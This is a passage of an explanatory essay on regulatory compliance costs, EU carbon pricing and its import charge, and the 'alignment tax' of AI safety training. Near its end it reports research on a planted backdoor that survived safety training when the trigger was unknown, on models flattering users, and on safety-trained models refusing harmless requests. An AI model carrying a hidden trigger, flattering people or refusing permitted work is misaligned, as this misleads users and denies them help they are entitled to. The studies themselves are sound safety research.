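The builder pays $2.05 million in wages, of which $45,070 (2.2%) is for compliance. Almost half of the compliance portion goes to managers whose job titles do not mention regulation.

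The method has two weaknesses. Each occupation's score is the same in every firm and year, so the measure misses the extra time existing staff spend on forms because of a new rule. It also doesn't subtract the work firms would do without regulation. For example, a builder would inspect some of its work even without a building code, but the measure counts all the inspection time as compliance.

Even so, the measure moves when rules change. A 2005 law exempted oil and gas producers from some environmental rules, and their compliance share fell by about 0.5 percentage points compared with related industries. It rose by about 0.6 points after the government tightened offshore drilling rules in response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill.

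### What firms spend

From 2002 to 2014, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory compliance. Half of all firms spent less than 0.9%, while a few spent more than 10%. Chemical manufacturers averaged 3.3%. Under a broader definition, which counts every regulatory task in full and adds tax work, the average across all firms was 3.33%.

The national total for 2014 depends on what it includes:

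| What the total includes | Cost in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Narrow definition, without firms that sell legal or compliance services | $79 billion |
| Narrow definition, all private workplaces | $103 billion |
| Broad definition, all private workplaces | $239 billion |
| Broad definition, with equipment | $289 billion |

The highest total was about 1.6% of GDP. Compliance wages grew by about 1% a year after inflation, roughly half as fast as the economy.

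The two example firms from the first section have wage bills of 32 and 37 and profits of 8 and 3. At these shares, compliance work takes 5% to 13% of the first firm's profit and 17% to 41% of the second's if neither can raise its prices.

### Why medium-sized firms pay most

The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. In the published version of the study, Trebbi and Zhang report that this share is 47% larger at firms of about 500 employees than at the smallest firms, and 18% larger than at the largest.

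The share of payroll spent on compliance rises with firm size at first because many rules exempt small firms or impose lighter requirements on them. It falls among larger firms because some compliance costs are fixed. A compliance manager who costs $100,000 accounts for 0.4% of a $25 million payroll but only 0.04% of a payroll ten times as large. Large firms also concentrate the work among fewer people, and the share done by specialists almost triples between firms of 50 and 5,000 employees.

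Small firms could also spend less because inspectors rarely visit them. To test this, Trebbi and colleagues separated tasks that respond to new federal requirements from tasks that respond to growth in agencies' enforcement staff. The first group accounted for 97% of the gap between the smallest and medium-sized firms. But the test is based on the number of federal staff, not on which firms they inspect, and it leaves out state inspectors. State inspectors may visit large plants far more often than small ones, as in Rhode Island, so enforcement may matter more than the test suggests.

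The pattern would be misleading if staff in the same occupation did more regulatory work in small firms. Trebbi and colleagues checked this with 14 million job advertisements and found that, for the same occupation, medium-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large ones. The true difference may therefore be larger than they estimated.

This pattern gives small firms an advantage over medium-sized competitors and makes growth more expensive. Firms that grow past 500 employees start to gain an advantage too. Trebbi and Zhang suggested in an early version of their paper that this could leave the economy with too few medium-sized firms, though they had only correlations to support it.

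The advantage is modest in money terms. On the narrow definition, compliance costs at the smallest and medium-sized firms differ by about half a percentage point of the wage bill, which for the first example firm is 0.16% of revenue, or 2% of profit. The French rules that start at 50 employees cost firms several times as much, the equivalent of 2.3% of labor costs.

Low compliance shares among small firms also do not show that starting a business is easy. The measure does not identify the one-time cost of learning the rules and getting permits, and it leaves out people who gave up before opening.

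### What payrolls leave out

The payroll figures include only the time of a firm's own staff. Adding equipment raises the broad total by about a fifth, but still leaves out structures such as reinforced walls and mine drainage. The wage data exclude benefits such as health insurance, which makes the dollar totals too low. The totals also exclude most of the cost of the labor rules in the previous section, because a rule such as a higher minimum wage makes every hour of work more expensive without adding compliance work.

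Outside lawyers, accountants and consultants appear to be a small omission. Trebbi and colleagues cite two surveys by trade associations:

| Share of compliance cost | Finance, 2006 | Manufacturing, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff | 93.9% | 68.4% |
| Equipment and other capital | 3.3% | 13.4% |
| Outside advisers | 2.8% | 8.7% |

If every firm used outside advisers as much as manufacturers do, including the advisers' work would raise the broad average from 3.33% to about 3.8% of wages. The national totals for all private workplaces already count some of this work, because they include law and accounting firms. The surveys don't show whether small firms rely more on advisers. If they do, part of their apparent advantage comes from using advisers for work that larger firms give to their own employees.

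Payroll data don't record delay or the products and investments that firms give up because of a rule, and these may be the largest omissions. The evidence on their size is weak. The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* describes a study that counted how often companies' annual reports mention federal agencies taking action. Profitability was 1.35% lower among the 25% of companies with the most mentions than among similar companies in the 25% with the fewest. This gap could include lost opportunities as well as compliance spending, but the study does not show that regulation caused it.

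### Paperwork hours

Federal agencies must estimate how many hours the public will spend on each form they require. The economist Joseph Kalmenovitz added up these estimates for 1980 to 2020. His summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure* (2023), puts the total at 292 billion hours, an average of 3.2% of US working hours per year.

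The paperwork figure is close to the 3.33% of wages that firms spend under the broad definition, but it includes the time households spend on their own tax returns (2.7 billion hours in 2011) and leaves out state and local rules and any compliance work that does not involve a federal form. It also relies on agencies' forecasts of how long forms take, which nobody checks against the hours people actually spend.

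Trebbi and colleagues removed individual tax returns from the official hours to make the comparison closer. Their narrow definition then gave 49% of the agencies' estimated hours, and their broad definition gave 121%. The two methods therefore agree on the rough size of the burden, but not closely enough to show which definition is right.

Paperwork has grown since then. The White House budget office (OMB 2023) reported 11.4 billion hours for fiscal year 2018, and the American Action Forum later counted more than 12.1 billion, a record at the time. If 160 million people work 1,800 hours a year, 12.1 billion hours would be about 4.2% of working hours. The American Action Forum estimated in *The Hidden Cost of Federal Paperwork* that federal paperwork costs at least $277 billion a year in total, and perhaps more than $423 billion, including the value of people's time.

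### Totals in the trillions

Business groups and politicians often cite much larger totals. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) uses an estimate of $2.1 trillion a year from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation. *The Cost of Federal Regulation to the U.S. Economy* (Crain and Crain, 2023), a study for the National Association of Manufacturers, gives the largest prominent figure, putting the cost of federal rules in 2022 at $3.079 trillion, or 12% of GDP. The association still uses this figure.

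| Type of regulation | Cost, $ billions | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 2,067 | Comparing GDP across countries |
| Environmental | 588 | Adding up agencies' estimates |
| Tax compliance | 300 | Hours spent × $58.21 |
| Workplace safety and homeland security | 124 | Adding up agencies' estimates |

Two thirds of the total is for economic regulation, meaning rules about who can sell what, where and on what terms. To estimate this part, Crain and Crain used a score from IMD, a Swiss business school, for how well a country's laws and regulations support competitive businesses. Across 36 countries from 2000 to 2022, one more point on this score went with about 6.2% more GDP per person. The United States scored 6.9, and the five top countries, led by Finland, scored about 8.1. The gap of 1.2 points implies a loss of about 7.5% of GDP, or $1.98 trillion. (The study's text gives this figure,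 but its table gives $2.067 trillion without explaining the difference.)

The estimate is imprecise even if the method is sound. The 6.2% figure has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the cost runs from about $1.3 trillion to $2.7 trillion.

The method has drawn heavy criticism. The Economic Policy Institute's *NAM's "Cost of Regulations" Estimate*, written about a 2014 study by the same economists, objected that the scores they used did not refer to federal rules. A low American score could reflect state and local rules, or American executives complaining more than Scandinavian ones. The same objection applies to the 2023 study, which also relies on a general score and has three Nordic countries among its top five. Better regulation may also be a result of wealth rather than a cause of it, because rich countries can afford better regulators. If the score reflects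 environmental rules, adding $588 billion for them counts part of their cost twice.

Crain and Crain reply to a different criticism, that their total is far above the government's, by pointing out that OMB's totals leave out independent agencies, minor rules, rules more than ten years old and lost economic output. OMB's draft report for fiscal year 2023 put the cost of the rules it measured at only $15 billion to $19 billion, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government's Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs* (2025). Crain and Crain also say that scores from other sources give similar results. The GW center defended the 2014 study as a useful but imperfect look at costs that other methods miss.

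OMB's figures have gaps, but those gaps do not show that a difference in national scores measures the cost of federal rules. Bombardini, Trebbi and Zhang (2024) found in *Measuring the Costs and Benefits of Regulation* that most progress so far has been in measuring what private firms spend on compliance, and that costs to society as a whole remain much harder to estimate. The $2 trillion is therefore best read as a guess about how much richer the United States would be with better regulation, not an estimate of what firms spend to comply.

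Crain and Crain also surveyed 283 manufacturers about their compliance staff. From the answers, they estimated that all US manufacturers spend $349 billion a year on such staff, or 40% of the $870 billion payroll reported in the same study. For manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees, the estimate is $140 billion, more than their total payroll of $106 billion. Benefits, which payroll excludes, could explain part of the excess, but the estimate would still leave these firms almost no money to pay production workers.

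The error probably comes from how the survey answers were scaled up. The estimate multiplies the average cost per small firm in the survey, about $669,000, by the total number of small manufacturers, 210,000. Those manufacturers have an average of only nine employees, and the firms that answered were probably much larger. The reported 6% margin of error does not account for this difference in size.

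They also disagree with Trebbi and colleagues about which firms pay most. In their main estimates, firms with fewer than 50 employees pay $14,700 per employee and firms with 100 or more pay $12,200. This gap comes entirely from environmental rules, which cost small firms an estimated $6,000 per employee and large firms $1,800. Without those rules, small firms would pay $8,700 per employee and large firms $10,300.

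## Carbon prices in cement, steel and other energy-intensive industries

Most of the rules described so far cost the average firm a few percent of its revenue or less. A carbon price, which makes firms pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) they emit, is also a small cost for most manufacturers. But cement and steel makers emit so much CO2 for each euro of sales that its cost could exceed their profit.

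The main evidence comes from the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005 and covers more than 12,000 power and manufacturing plants in 31 countries (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*). The system caps total emissions and issues one allowance for each tonne under the cap. Governments auction some allowances and give others to manufacturers for free, and plants can trade them. Every year, each plant must hand in one allowance for each tonne it emitted.

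### What carbon costs a cement or steel maker

To make cement, a plant heats limestone in a kiln until it releases CO2. About 60% of the plant's emissions come from the limestone itself, so switching to a cleaner fuel cannot eliminate them. European plants emit roughly 0.6 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement. The average auction price of an allowance in the third quarter of 2026 was €82.32, the figure that Crane (2026), in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, reports for the EU's import charge, which follows the auctions. Without free allowances, the carbon cost is therefore:

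0.6 × €82.32 = €49 per tonne of cement

Suppose cement sells for €100 a tonne and earns a profit of €15 before any carbon cost. A plant that had to buy all its allowances, at €49 per tonne of cement, and could not raise its price would lose €34 on every tonne. If it received 90% of its allowances free, it would pay €4.90 per tonne and keep about two thirds of its profit.

Making steel from iron ore in a blast furnace emits about 1.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. The table uses an assumed price of €650 a tonne for this steel and an assumed profit margin of 5%.

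| | Cement | Blast-furnace steel |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon cost per tonne, no free allowances | €49 | €156 |
| As a share of price | 49% | 24% |
| As a share of profit | 329% | 481% |
| Carbon cost per tonne, 90% free | €4.90 | €15.60 |
| As a share of price | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| As a share of profit | 33% | 48% |

Prices and margins vary between plants and years, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. If cement sold for €130, carbon would still cost 38% of the price. The 24% figure for steel is about twenty times the share of the value of their shipments that American metal producers spent on running pollution controls in 2005. A plant that melts scrap in an electric furnace directly emits only about 0.1 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, which costs about €8. A high carbon price could therefore move production from blast furnaces to scrap furnaces within Europe, as well as to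 other countries.

Cement is expensive to transport, which protects European plants from imports, but a large enough carbon cost can make imports competitive. Suppose foreign cement costs the same to make and can reach a European port for €25 a tonne. If European plants face a carbon cost of €49 a tonne, the importer has €24 left to spend on trucks. At 10 cents per tonne-kilometer, it can match the cost of a local plant up to 240 kilometers inland. With 90% free allowances, the carbon cost falls to €4.90, which is less than the sea freight, so the importer cannot compete on cost anywhere.

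### How the EU decides which industries might move

The EU uses the term "carbon leakage" for a relocation effect that moves emissions to places with weaker climate rules. It gives more free allowances to industries that it considers at risk of this. To identify them, the EU's 2010 decision started with a cost share, which Colmer and colleagues describe:

carbon cost share = (direct + indirect emissions) × €30 / value added

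Indirect emissions come from generating the electricity an industry buys. The EU combined this cost share with trade intensity:

trade intensity = (imports + exports) / (EU sales + imports)

An industry qualified for extra free allowances if its carbon cost was at least 5% of value added and its trade intensity, counting only trade with countries outside the system, was above 10%. It also qualified if either figure alone was above 30%, so a heavily traded industry could qualify even if it emitted very little.

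Since 2021 the EU has multiplied an industry's trade intensity by its emissions intensity, measured in kilograms of CO2 per euro of value added. An industry generally qualifies if the result is above 0.2. If a €100 tonne of cement emits 600 kilograms of CO2 and contains €45 of value added, its emissions intensity is 13.3. With a trade intensity of 10%, the result is 1.33, more than six times the threshold. An industry with a trade intensity of 33% needs only 0.6 kilograms per euro to qualify, which at €82 a tonne of CO2 is a carbon cost of about 5% of value added.

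Multiplying emissions intensity by trade intensity roughly predicts how much business an industry will lose. Emissions intensity determines how much its costs rise, and trade intensity stands in for how easily foreign competitors can take its customers. The formula ranks industries but does not estimate how much production will move, which requires a measure of how customers respond to prices. Harasztosi and Lindner estimate that Hungarian exporters lose 3.64% of sales volume for each 1% rise in price. If that rate applied to steel, a cost increase of 2.4% of the price would reduce sales by about 9%, and one of 24% would eliminate most of them. A 24% increase is far outside the range of price changes they studied, so the second result is only a rough guess.

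Trade intensity is also an imperfect measure of the risk. Little cement crosses the EU's borders as long as freight costs more than the carbon price adds, but trade could grow quickly if plants had to buy all their allowances. The formula ignores the cost of building a new plant, which was the strongest obstacle to relocation in the American trade studies.

### What happened to French manufacturers

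Colmer and colleagues studied French manufacturers from 1996 to 2012. The EU's emissions trading system covers only plants above certain sizes, so they could match regulated firms with similar unregulated ones and compare how the two groups changed after 2000. They calculated emissions from each firm's fuel use, which the French government had surveyed since before the system began.

| Effect on regulated firms | 2005–2007 | 2008–2012 | 95% range, 2008–2012 |
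|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions | −14.0% | −16.3% | −31% to −2% |
| Value added | −5.0% | +9.7% | −6% to +25% |
| Employment | −0.2% | +4.6% | −5% to +14% |
| Capital | +8.3% | +10.5% | −1% to +22% |
| Imports | +1.9% | +4.5% | −10% to +19% |
| Imports weighted by carbon intensity | +2.7% | −2.6% | −29% to +24% |

Emissions fell significantly in both periods, and no estimate for value added, employment or imports was statistically significant. Colmer and colleagues calculated that the system cut French industrial emissions by an average of 5.4 million tonnes a year from 2005 to 2012.

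If firms had reduced their emissions by buying carbon-intensive parts from abroad, their imports should have risen and their value added should have fallen. Colmer and colleagues estimated how much imports could explain by combining the top of the range for imports, an increase of 18.6%, with the usual relationship between imports and emissions intensity. Imports could account for at most a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added. This limit is rough because the relationship comes from a simple correlation across firms before the system began.

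Firms mostly seem to have reduced emissions by investing in more efficient equipment, such as better boilers. They did not noticeably switch to natural gas or buy more of their energy as electricity. Colmer and colleagues explain the lack of economic harm with a model in which a firm can pay a fixed sum for equipment that lowers its running costs. Suppose a boiler costs €1 million and saves €80,000 of fuel and 2,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. Over twenty years at a 7% discount rate, the fuel savings are worth about €0.9 million, so the firm does not buy it. A carbon price of €15 adds €30,000 a year to the savings, raising their value to about €1.25 million. The firm then buys the boiler and spends less on fuel than it did before the carbon price.

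The emissions result is less certain than the headline figures suggest. When Colmer and colleagues required a very close match between regulated and unregulated firms, they lost almost half their sample and found no statistically significant effects. They also could not observe closures directly, and they studied only firms present in all four periods. This could produce survivor bias, though regulated firms were no more likely than others to drop out of the data.

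Studies of other countries also found no general harm to regulated firms, according to Colmer and colleagues' literature review. They found a reduction in emissions in Norway but none in Germany or Lithuania.

These studies are a weak test of the effects of a high carbon price, because carbon was cheap at the time. After 2008, allowances mostly cost between €8 and €15 a tonne. The average regulated firm in the French data emitted about 82,000 tonnes of CO2 in 2000 and had value added of €55.6 million. At €15 a tonne, buying allowances for all its emissions would have cost 2.2% of value added. At the 2026 price, the same emissions would cost 12%. The ranges in the table are too wide to reveal a modest response to a 2.2% cost.

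### Whether free allowances hid the effect

Regulated manufacturers received most of their allowances free in these years, so they may have had little reason to leave. Colmer and colleagues argue that free allowances should not change a firm's decisions at the margin, because a firm that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it. Each tonne of emissions therefore costs the firm the market price, whether or not it paid for the allowance. They acknowledge that they had no credible way to test the effect of free allocation.

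The reply explains why firms reduced emissions despite receiving free allowances, but it is less convincing for relocation. What matters for relocation is whether a firm keeps its free allowances when it stops producing. The gain from making one more tonne of cement is:

price − cost − carbon price × (emissions − free allowances earned by making it)

Consider the cement plant above, with a profit of €15 before carbon costs and free allowances worth €44 per tonne of cement:

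| | Plant keeps allowances if it closes | Plant loses allowances if it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings if it produces | €10 | €10 |
| Earnings if it closes | €44 | €0 |

If the plant could keep its allowances after closing, it would earn more by shutting down and selling them, and its customers would buy imports, but it keeps producing if closing means losing them. Under either rule, it gains €82 for each tonne of CO2 it avoids while making the same amount of cement. EU plants that close generally stop receiving allowances, so free allocation gives them a reason to keep producing in the EU and still rewards them for cutting emissions.

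The French results therefore show that a modest carbon price combined with free allowances reduced emissions without detectable relocation, but not that the same firms would have stayed if they had paid for every tonne. Free allowances were still plentiful in 2026, when Gompertz, Cowley and Gallagher described them in *EU ETS free allowances* as being in surplus and asked whether producers should sell, hold or surrender them.

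### Market power and imports in US cement

Even a carbon price that matches the harm from emissions can do more damage than good in an industry like cement. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016) found this in *Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* by modeling several carbon policies for the US cement industry, including their long-run effects. Those effects matter because cement plants are expensive and most regions have only a few.

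The first problem is market power. Suppose a plant with few local competitors sells cement for $120 a tonne, although it costs $85 to make and causes $30 of climate damage. Society gains $5 from selling a tonne to a buyer who values it at exactly $120. If a carbon price adds $30 a tonne to the plant's costs, the plant raises its price and that buyer no longer buys. The plant now pays for all the damage it causes, but society loses the $5 gain. If the damage were $60, society would be better off without the sale.

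Imports are the second problem. If buyers switch to foreign cement that causes the same emissions, the switch adds freight costs without reducing emissions. Together, these problems can make a full carbon price worse for society than none.

In an earlier version of their paper, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013) considered production subsidies that offset part of the compliance cost, and border taxes on the emissions from making imports. A subsidy for each tonne produced works much like free allowances tied to output. It keeps prices lower and helps domestic plants compete with imports, but it gives buyers less reason to cut their use of cement. A border tax removes the cost advantage of imports, but it also weakens the competition that limits what domestic plants can charge. Neither policy is therefore clearly better in a concentrated industry.

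### The EU's charge on imports

The EU chose a border tax, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 1, 2026, importers have owed a charge on the emissions from making the aluminum, cement, electricity, fertilizers, hydrogen, iron and steel they bring into the EU (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026). Before then, they only had to report the emissions.

An importer must buy one certificate for each tonne of CO2, after two deductions that Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, describes. One matches the free allowances that EU producers receive, and the other gives credit for any carbon price paid abroad. Leaving aside carbon prices abroad, the charge on a tonne of product is:

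(emissions − free allocation adjustment) × certificate price

The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* explains that the certificate price is the weighted average from allowance auctions, so that EU producers and importers face the same carbon cost. The table applies the formula to cement at a carbon price of €82.32 a tonne. It assumes an initial free allocation adjustment of 0.54 tonnes, or 90% of the European plant's emissions.

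| Cement plant | With free allocation | Without free allocation |
|---|---|---|
| European, 0.6 tonnes of CO2 | €4.90 | €49 |
| Foreign, 0.6 tonnes of CO2 | €4.90 | €49 |
| Foreign, 0.8 tonnes of CO2 | €21 | €66 |

For two equally clean plants, the cost gap disappears at any carbon price. G in the relocation formula introduced at the start falls to zero for sales within the EU, because a firm that moves abroad still pays for carbon when it sells to European customers. A dirtier foreign plant pays more because the deduction does not rise with its emissions.

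The charge leaves other gaps. It applies only to imports, so European steel sold in Asia still competes with steel from producers who may pay nothing for carbon. Foreign producers can also send their cleanest output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which reduces what they pay without reducing their emissions. Manufacturers who use steel can also lose business, even if steelmakers do not. If a machine contains a tonne of steel and sells for €5,000, a full carbon price on the steel adds about 3% to the machine's cost in Europe, while an imported machine may escape the charge. The Commission has proposed extending the charge to 180 products made from steel and aluminum (Silva, 2026, *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension*).

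### Early evidence on the import charge

The certificate price was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 for the second, according to Argus Media's *CBAM certificate price at €75.28/t CO2e in 2Q26* (2026), and rose 9% in the third. Importers have not yet paid any of this, because they can buy certificates for their 2026 imports only from February 2027. They must surrender them by the end of that September.

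It is too early to judge the effect on trade. The first year is not over, and importers had a reason to stock up before the charge began, so any fall in imports early in 2026 may have been temporary. The 3.3% fall in emissions from EU industrial plants in 2025, which Silva also reports, came before the charge took effect. Cement, steel and chemicals were among the main contributors, but the fall could reflect cleaner production or lower output.

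Other governments responded sooner. If a foreign government collects its own carbon price, it keeps money that its exporters would otherwise pay to the EU. Once free allocation ends, a foreign cement plant that pays €20 per tonne of CO2 at home will owe the EU €37 per tonne of cement instead of €49. The trade publication CemNet reported in late 2025 that the charge was already moving several countries toward their own carbon markets. One was Turkey, the second-largest exporter of the covered goods to the EU by tonnage (Oral, 2026, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*). In November 2026 the EU included Turkey's system in its rules for deducting carbon prices paid abroad (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). The United Kingdom plans its own import charge for 2027, though it would cost importers significantly less than the EU's (Silva, 2026, *UK unveils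 indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*).

The EU has also become more cautious about making its own industry pay for carbon. Under a law adopted in 2023, free allowances for the covered goods shrink each year and end in 2034. But in July 2026 the Commission proposed extending free allowances until 2037 for some companies and slowing the decline of the emissions cap, according to Trading Economics' *EU Carbon Permits Hits 4-week Low* (2026). A draft from the European Parliament's lead negotiator would also increase free allocation. In *EU ETS amendments* (2026), written for the climate campaign group Sandbag, Neder objects that both proposals weaken the system. More free allowances would reduce the import charge, since importers deduct a matching amount. The charge would still close the cost gap between European and foreign producers, but both would pay for less of their carbon.

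## What alignment and safety work costs AI developers

No law requires most of the alignment and safety work that AI developers do, so most of its cost is not a compliance cost. But researchers can measure this cost the same way they measure compliance costs, against a baseline in which the developer skips the work.

The alignment tax is the extra cost, lost performance or delay that comes from aligning an AI system, compared with building an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of a system's performance, so people must choose between an unaligned system and none.

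Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2017 that aligning a very capable system would add significantly to its development time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took up the idea in a 2019 talk, which Wiktionary lists as the first known use of the term *alignment tax*, noting that he credited Yudkowsky. People can accept the tax or try to reduce it. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses two ways to reduce it: designing algorithms that are easier to align, and finding ways to align existing algorithms without making them less useful.

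Christiano hopes that aligned AI can match unaligned rivals, so that people who insist on alignment do not fall behind. This depends on the alignment tax being small, because a large one would give developers and their customers a strong reason to choose unaligned systems.

### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into one aligned enough to release.

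Leike suggested expressing lost performance as a running cost. If an aligned model has to write two answers and choose the better one to match the unaligned model, it uses twice as much compute, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it writes 1.3 answers on average, so the tax is 30%. (Leike's post says 40%, which counts an answer that the model would have written anyway.)

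The alignment tax can also be negative, depending on how performance is measured. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of translation and question answering. But on requests from OpenAI's own users, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

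This makes the baseline hard to define, as it was for a steel furnace that both pollutes less and makes better steel. A developer that cared nothing about safety would still train its model to follow instructions, because customers want that. The alignment tax therefore includes only the work beyond what such a developer would do anyway.

### Lost performance

The usual way to measure a performance tax is to test the same model before and after safety training:

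tax = (score before safety training) − (score after safety training)

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues applied this to two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained each model on about 10,000 examples in two stages, first to imitate safe answers and then to prefer the better of two answers. The table shows the tax in percentage points, calculated from their results. The "adjusted" columns show the tax after applying their method of reducing it, and a minus sign means the score rose.

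| Test | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, adjusted | Llama, ordinary | Llama, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 2.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 3.2 | 2.9 | −4.0 | −5.1 |
| General knowledge | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Following precise instructions | 12.4 | 0.4 | 24.0 | 9.6 |
| Choosing the more helpful or honest answer | 0.4 | −0.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Text altered to mislead the model | 10.6 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 2.6 |
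| Average | 5.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 1.4 |

The average doesn't show how widely the results varied between tests. Ordinary safety training barely changed the models' scores on tests of knowledge, but Llama's score for following precise instructions fell from 67.3% to 43.3%, a loss of more than a third. A customer who uses the model to fill in forms would notice this drop far more than one who asks it general questions.

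These figures measure the effect of adding safety training to two models that had already been through their makers' alignment training, so the "before" scores do not come from unaligned models. The added training used a simple academic recipe. A large developer can test many recipes and discard the ones that damage its product, so its losses are probably smaller.

### Reducing the loss

The adjusted method works on the individual steps of training. At each step, the training program calculates the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make its answers safer. Part of that change may also make the model worse at other tasks. Sun and colleagues' method removes this part as follows:

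1. Take a small set of examples of general tasks, such as answering factual questions. One to two hundred examples of each kind were enough.
2. Calculate the directions in which changes to the parameters would affect performance on those tasks.
3. Remove from the safety step any movement along those directions, and apply the rest.
4. Recalculate the directions every few steps, because they shift as the model changes.

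Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the safety step would change the first by 3 and the second by 4. If performance on general tasks depends only on the first, the method changes the second by 4 and leaves the first unchanged. The model becomes safer, but less so than with the full step.

This protects general ability only approximately, because it assumes each step is small, and it covers only the abilities that the examples represent. When Sun and colleagues used only examples of helpful answers, the model still lost much of its accuracy on factual questions.

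Developers can easily reduce the tax by giving up some safety, so a fair comparison has to include both. The next table shows both for the Qwen model. The last column is the score on a test of how well the model resists harmful requests.

| Training method | Average tax, points | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 0 | 44.8 |
| Ordinary safety training | 5.1 | 95.5 |
| Averaging the model with its earlier version | 2.4 | 73.4 |
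| Mixing in general examples | 2.9 | 73.2 |
| Training only a small set of added parameters | 14.1 | 100.0 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 1.9 | 97.1 |

Averaging and mixing roughly halved the tax but lost more than 40% of the safety gain. Training only a small set of added parameters gave a perfect safety score but nearly tripled the tax. The adjusted method did better than ordinary training on both measures for Qwen. For Llama, it lowered the safety score from 99.9 to 94.5, so part of the smaller tax came from weaker safety training.

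The method also takes longer. The first stage of training took 1 hour 49 minutes in the ordinary way, 2 hours 56 minutes with the adjustment, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general examples mixed in. The adjustment improves performance but adds about 60% to training time. The added expense is small because safety training on 10,000 examples takes so little time. The developer also bears it only once, while a loss of performance affects every customer for as long as the model is in use.

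### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and programming. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded that the leading reasoning models often had safety weaknesses at least as bad as those of other models. Developers therefore cannot rely on better reasoning to make a model safe.

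Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training added after models had learned to reason made them safer but less accurate on reasoning problems. Training examples that refused at once, with almost no reasoning, improved safety more than examples with longer reasoning, but also reduced accuracy more.

A likely explanation is that a model trained on abrupt refusals also learns to reason less about other questions. If so, better training examples could avoid part of the alignment tax. But customers pay for reasoning models mainly to solve hard problems, so even a modest loss of accuracy would be expensive for developers.

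### Whether the tax grows with the model

Most public measurements come from models far smaller than the ones leading developers sell. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarizes two older Anthropic studies that suggest the performance tax shrinks as models grow. Askell and colleagues (2021) found that large models lost little ability when a prompt instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The second study, from 2022, found that training on human ratings lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion.

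Sun and colleagues' results for three sizes of Qwen only partly fit this pattern. When models learned to prefer the better of two answers, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) lost 29% of its score for following precise instructions, the middle one (3 billion) lost 4% and the largest (7 billion) lost 2%. When they learned by imitating safe answers, the losses were 24%, 6% and 11%, so the largest model lost more than the middle one.

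Canale measured a different cost, the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed standard of safety. His formula is:

effort = a × (model size)^α

If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model. For example, with an α of 0.6, a model ten times as large needs only four times the effort. If the developer's budget also grows tenfold, safety's share of it falls by 60%. If α is above 1, safety takes a growing share of the budget and eventually uses up all of it.

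| Problem to correct | Estimated α | Effort for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky stated preferences | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Attacks on models that classify text | 0.60 | 4 times |
| Flattering the user | 0.89 | 8 times |

The first, second and fourth estimates come from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the third comes from a reanalysis of published data on another family of models. All four are below 1, which is encouraging, but Canale considers the estimate for flattery too uncertain to classify. For the first two problems, effort also rose faster among the larger models, almost in proportion to model size. He shows mathematically that when several problems with different values of α add up, measurements on small models underestimate how quickly the total will grow.

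A low estimate also does not show that safety training finds every problem. Canale planted a hidden fault that appeared only when a particular trigger was present. At most 256 training examples removed the fault when he knew the trigger, but it survived safety training in four of the five model sizes when he did not. A fault that nobody has found costs nothing until it causes harm. Similarly, the smelters that never met the lead standard reported low compliance costs.

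### Worse answers to harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model less useful when a request is harmless but sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Ordinary tests rarely include such requests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used prompts of this kind to compare four open models, with 27 billion to 72 billion parameters, with versions whose ability to refuse had been disabled. Another AI model judged which of the two answers was more helpful. They defined the cost of safety as:

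safety cost = share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the unaligned model

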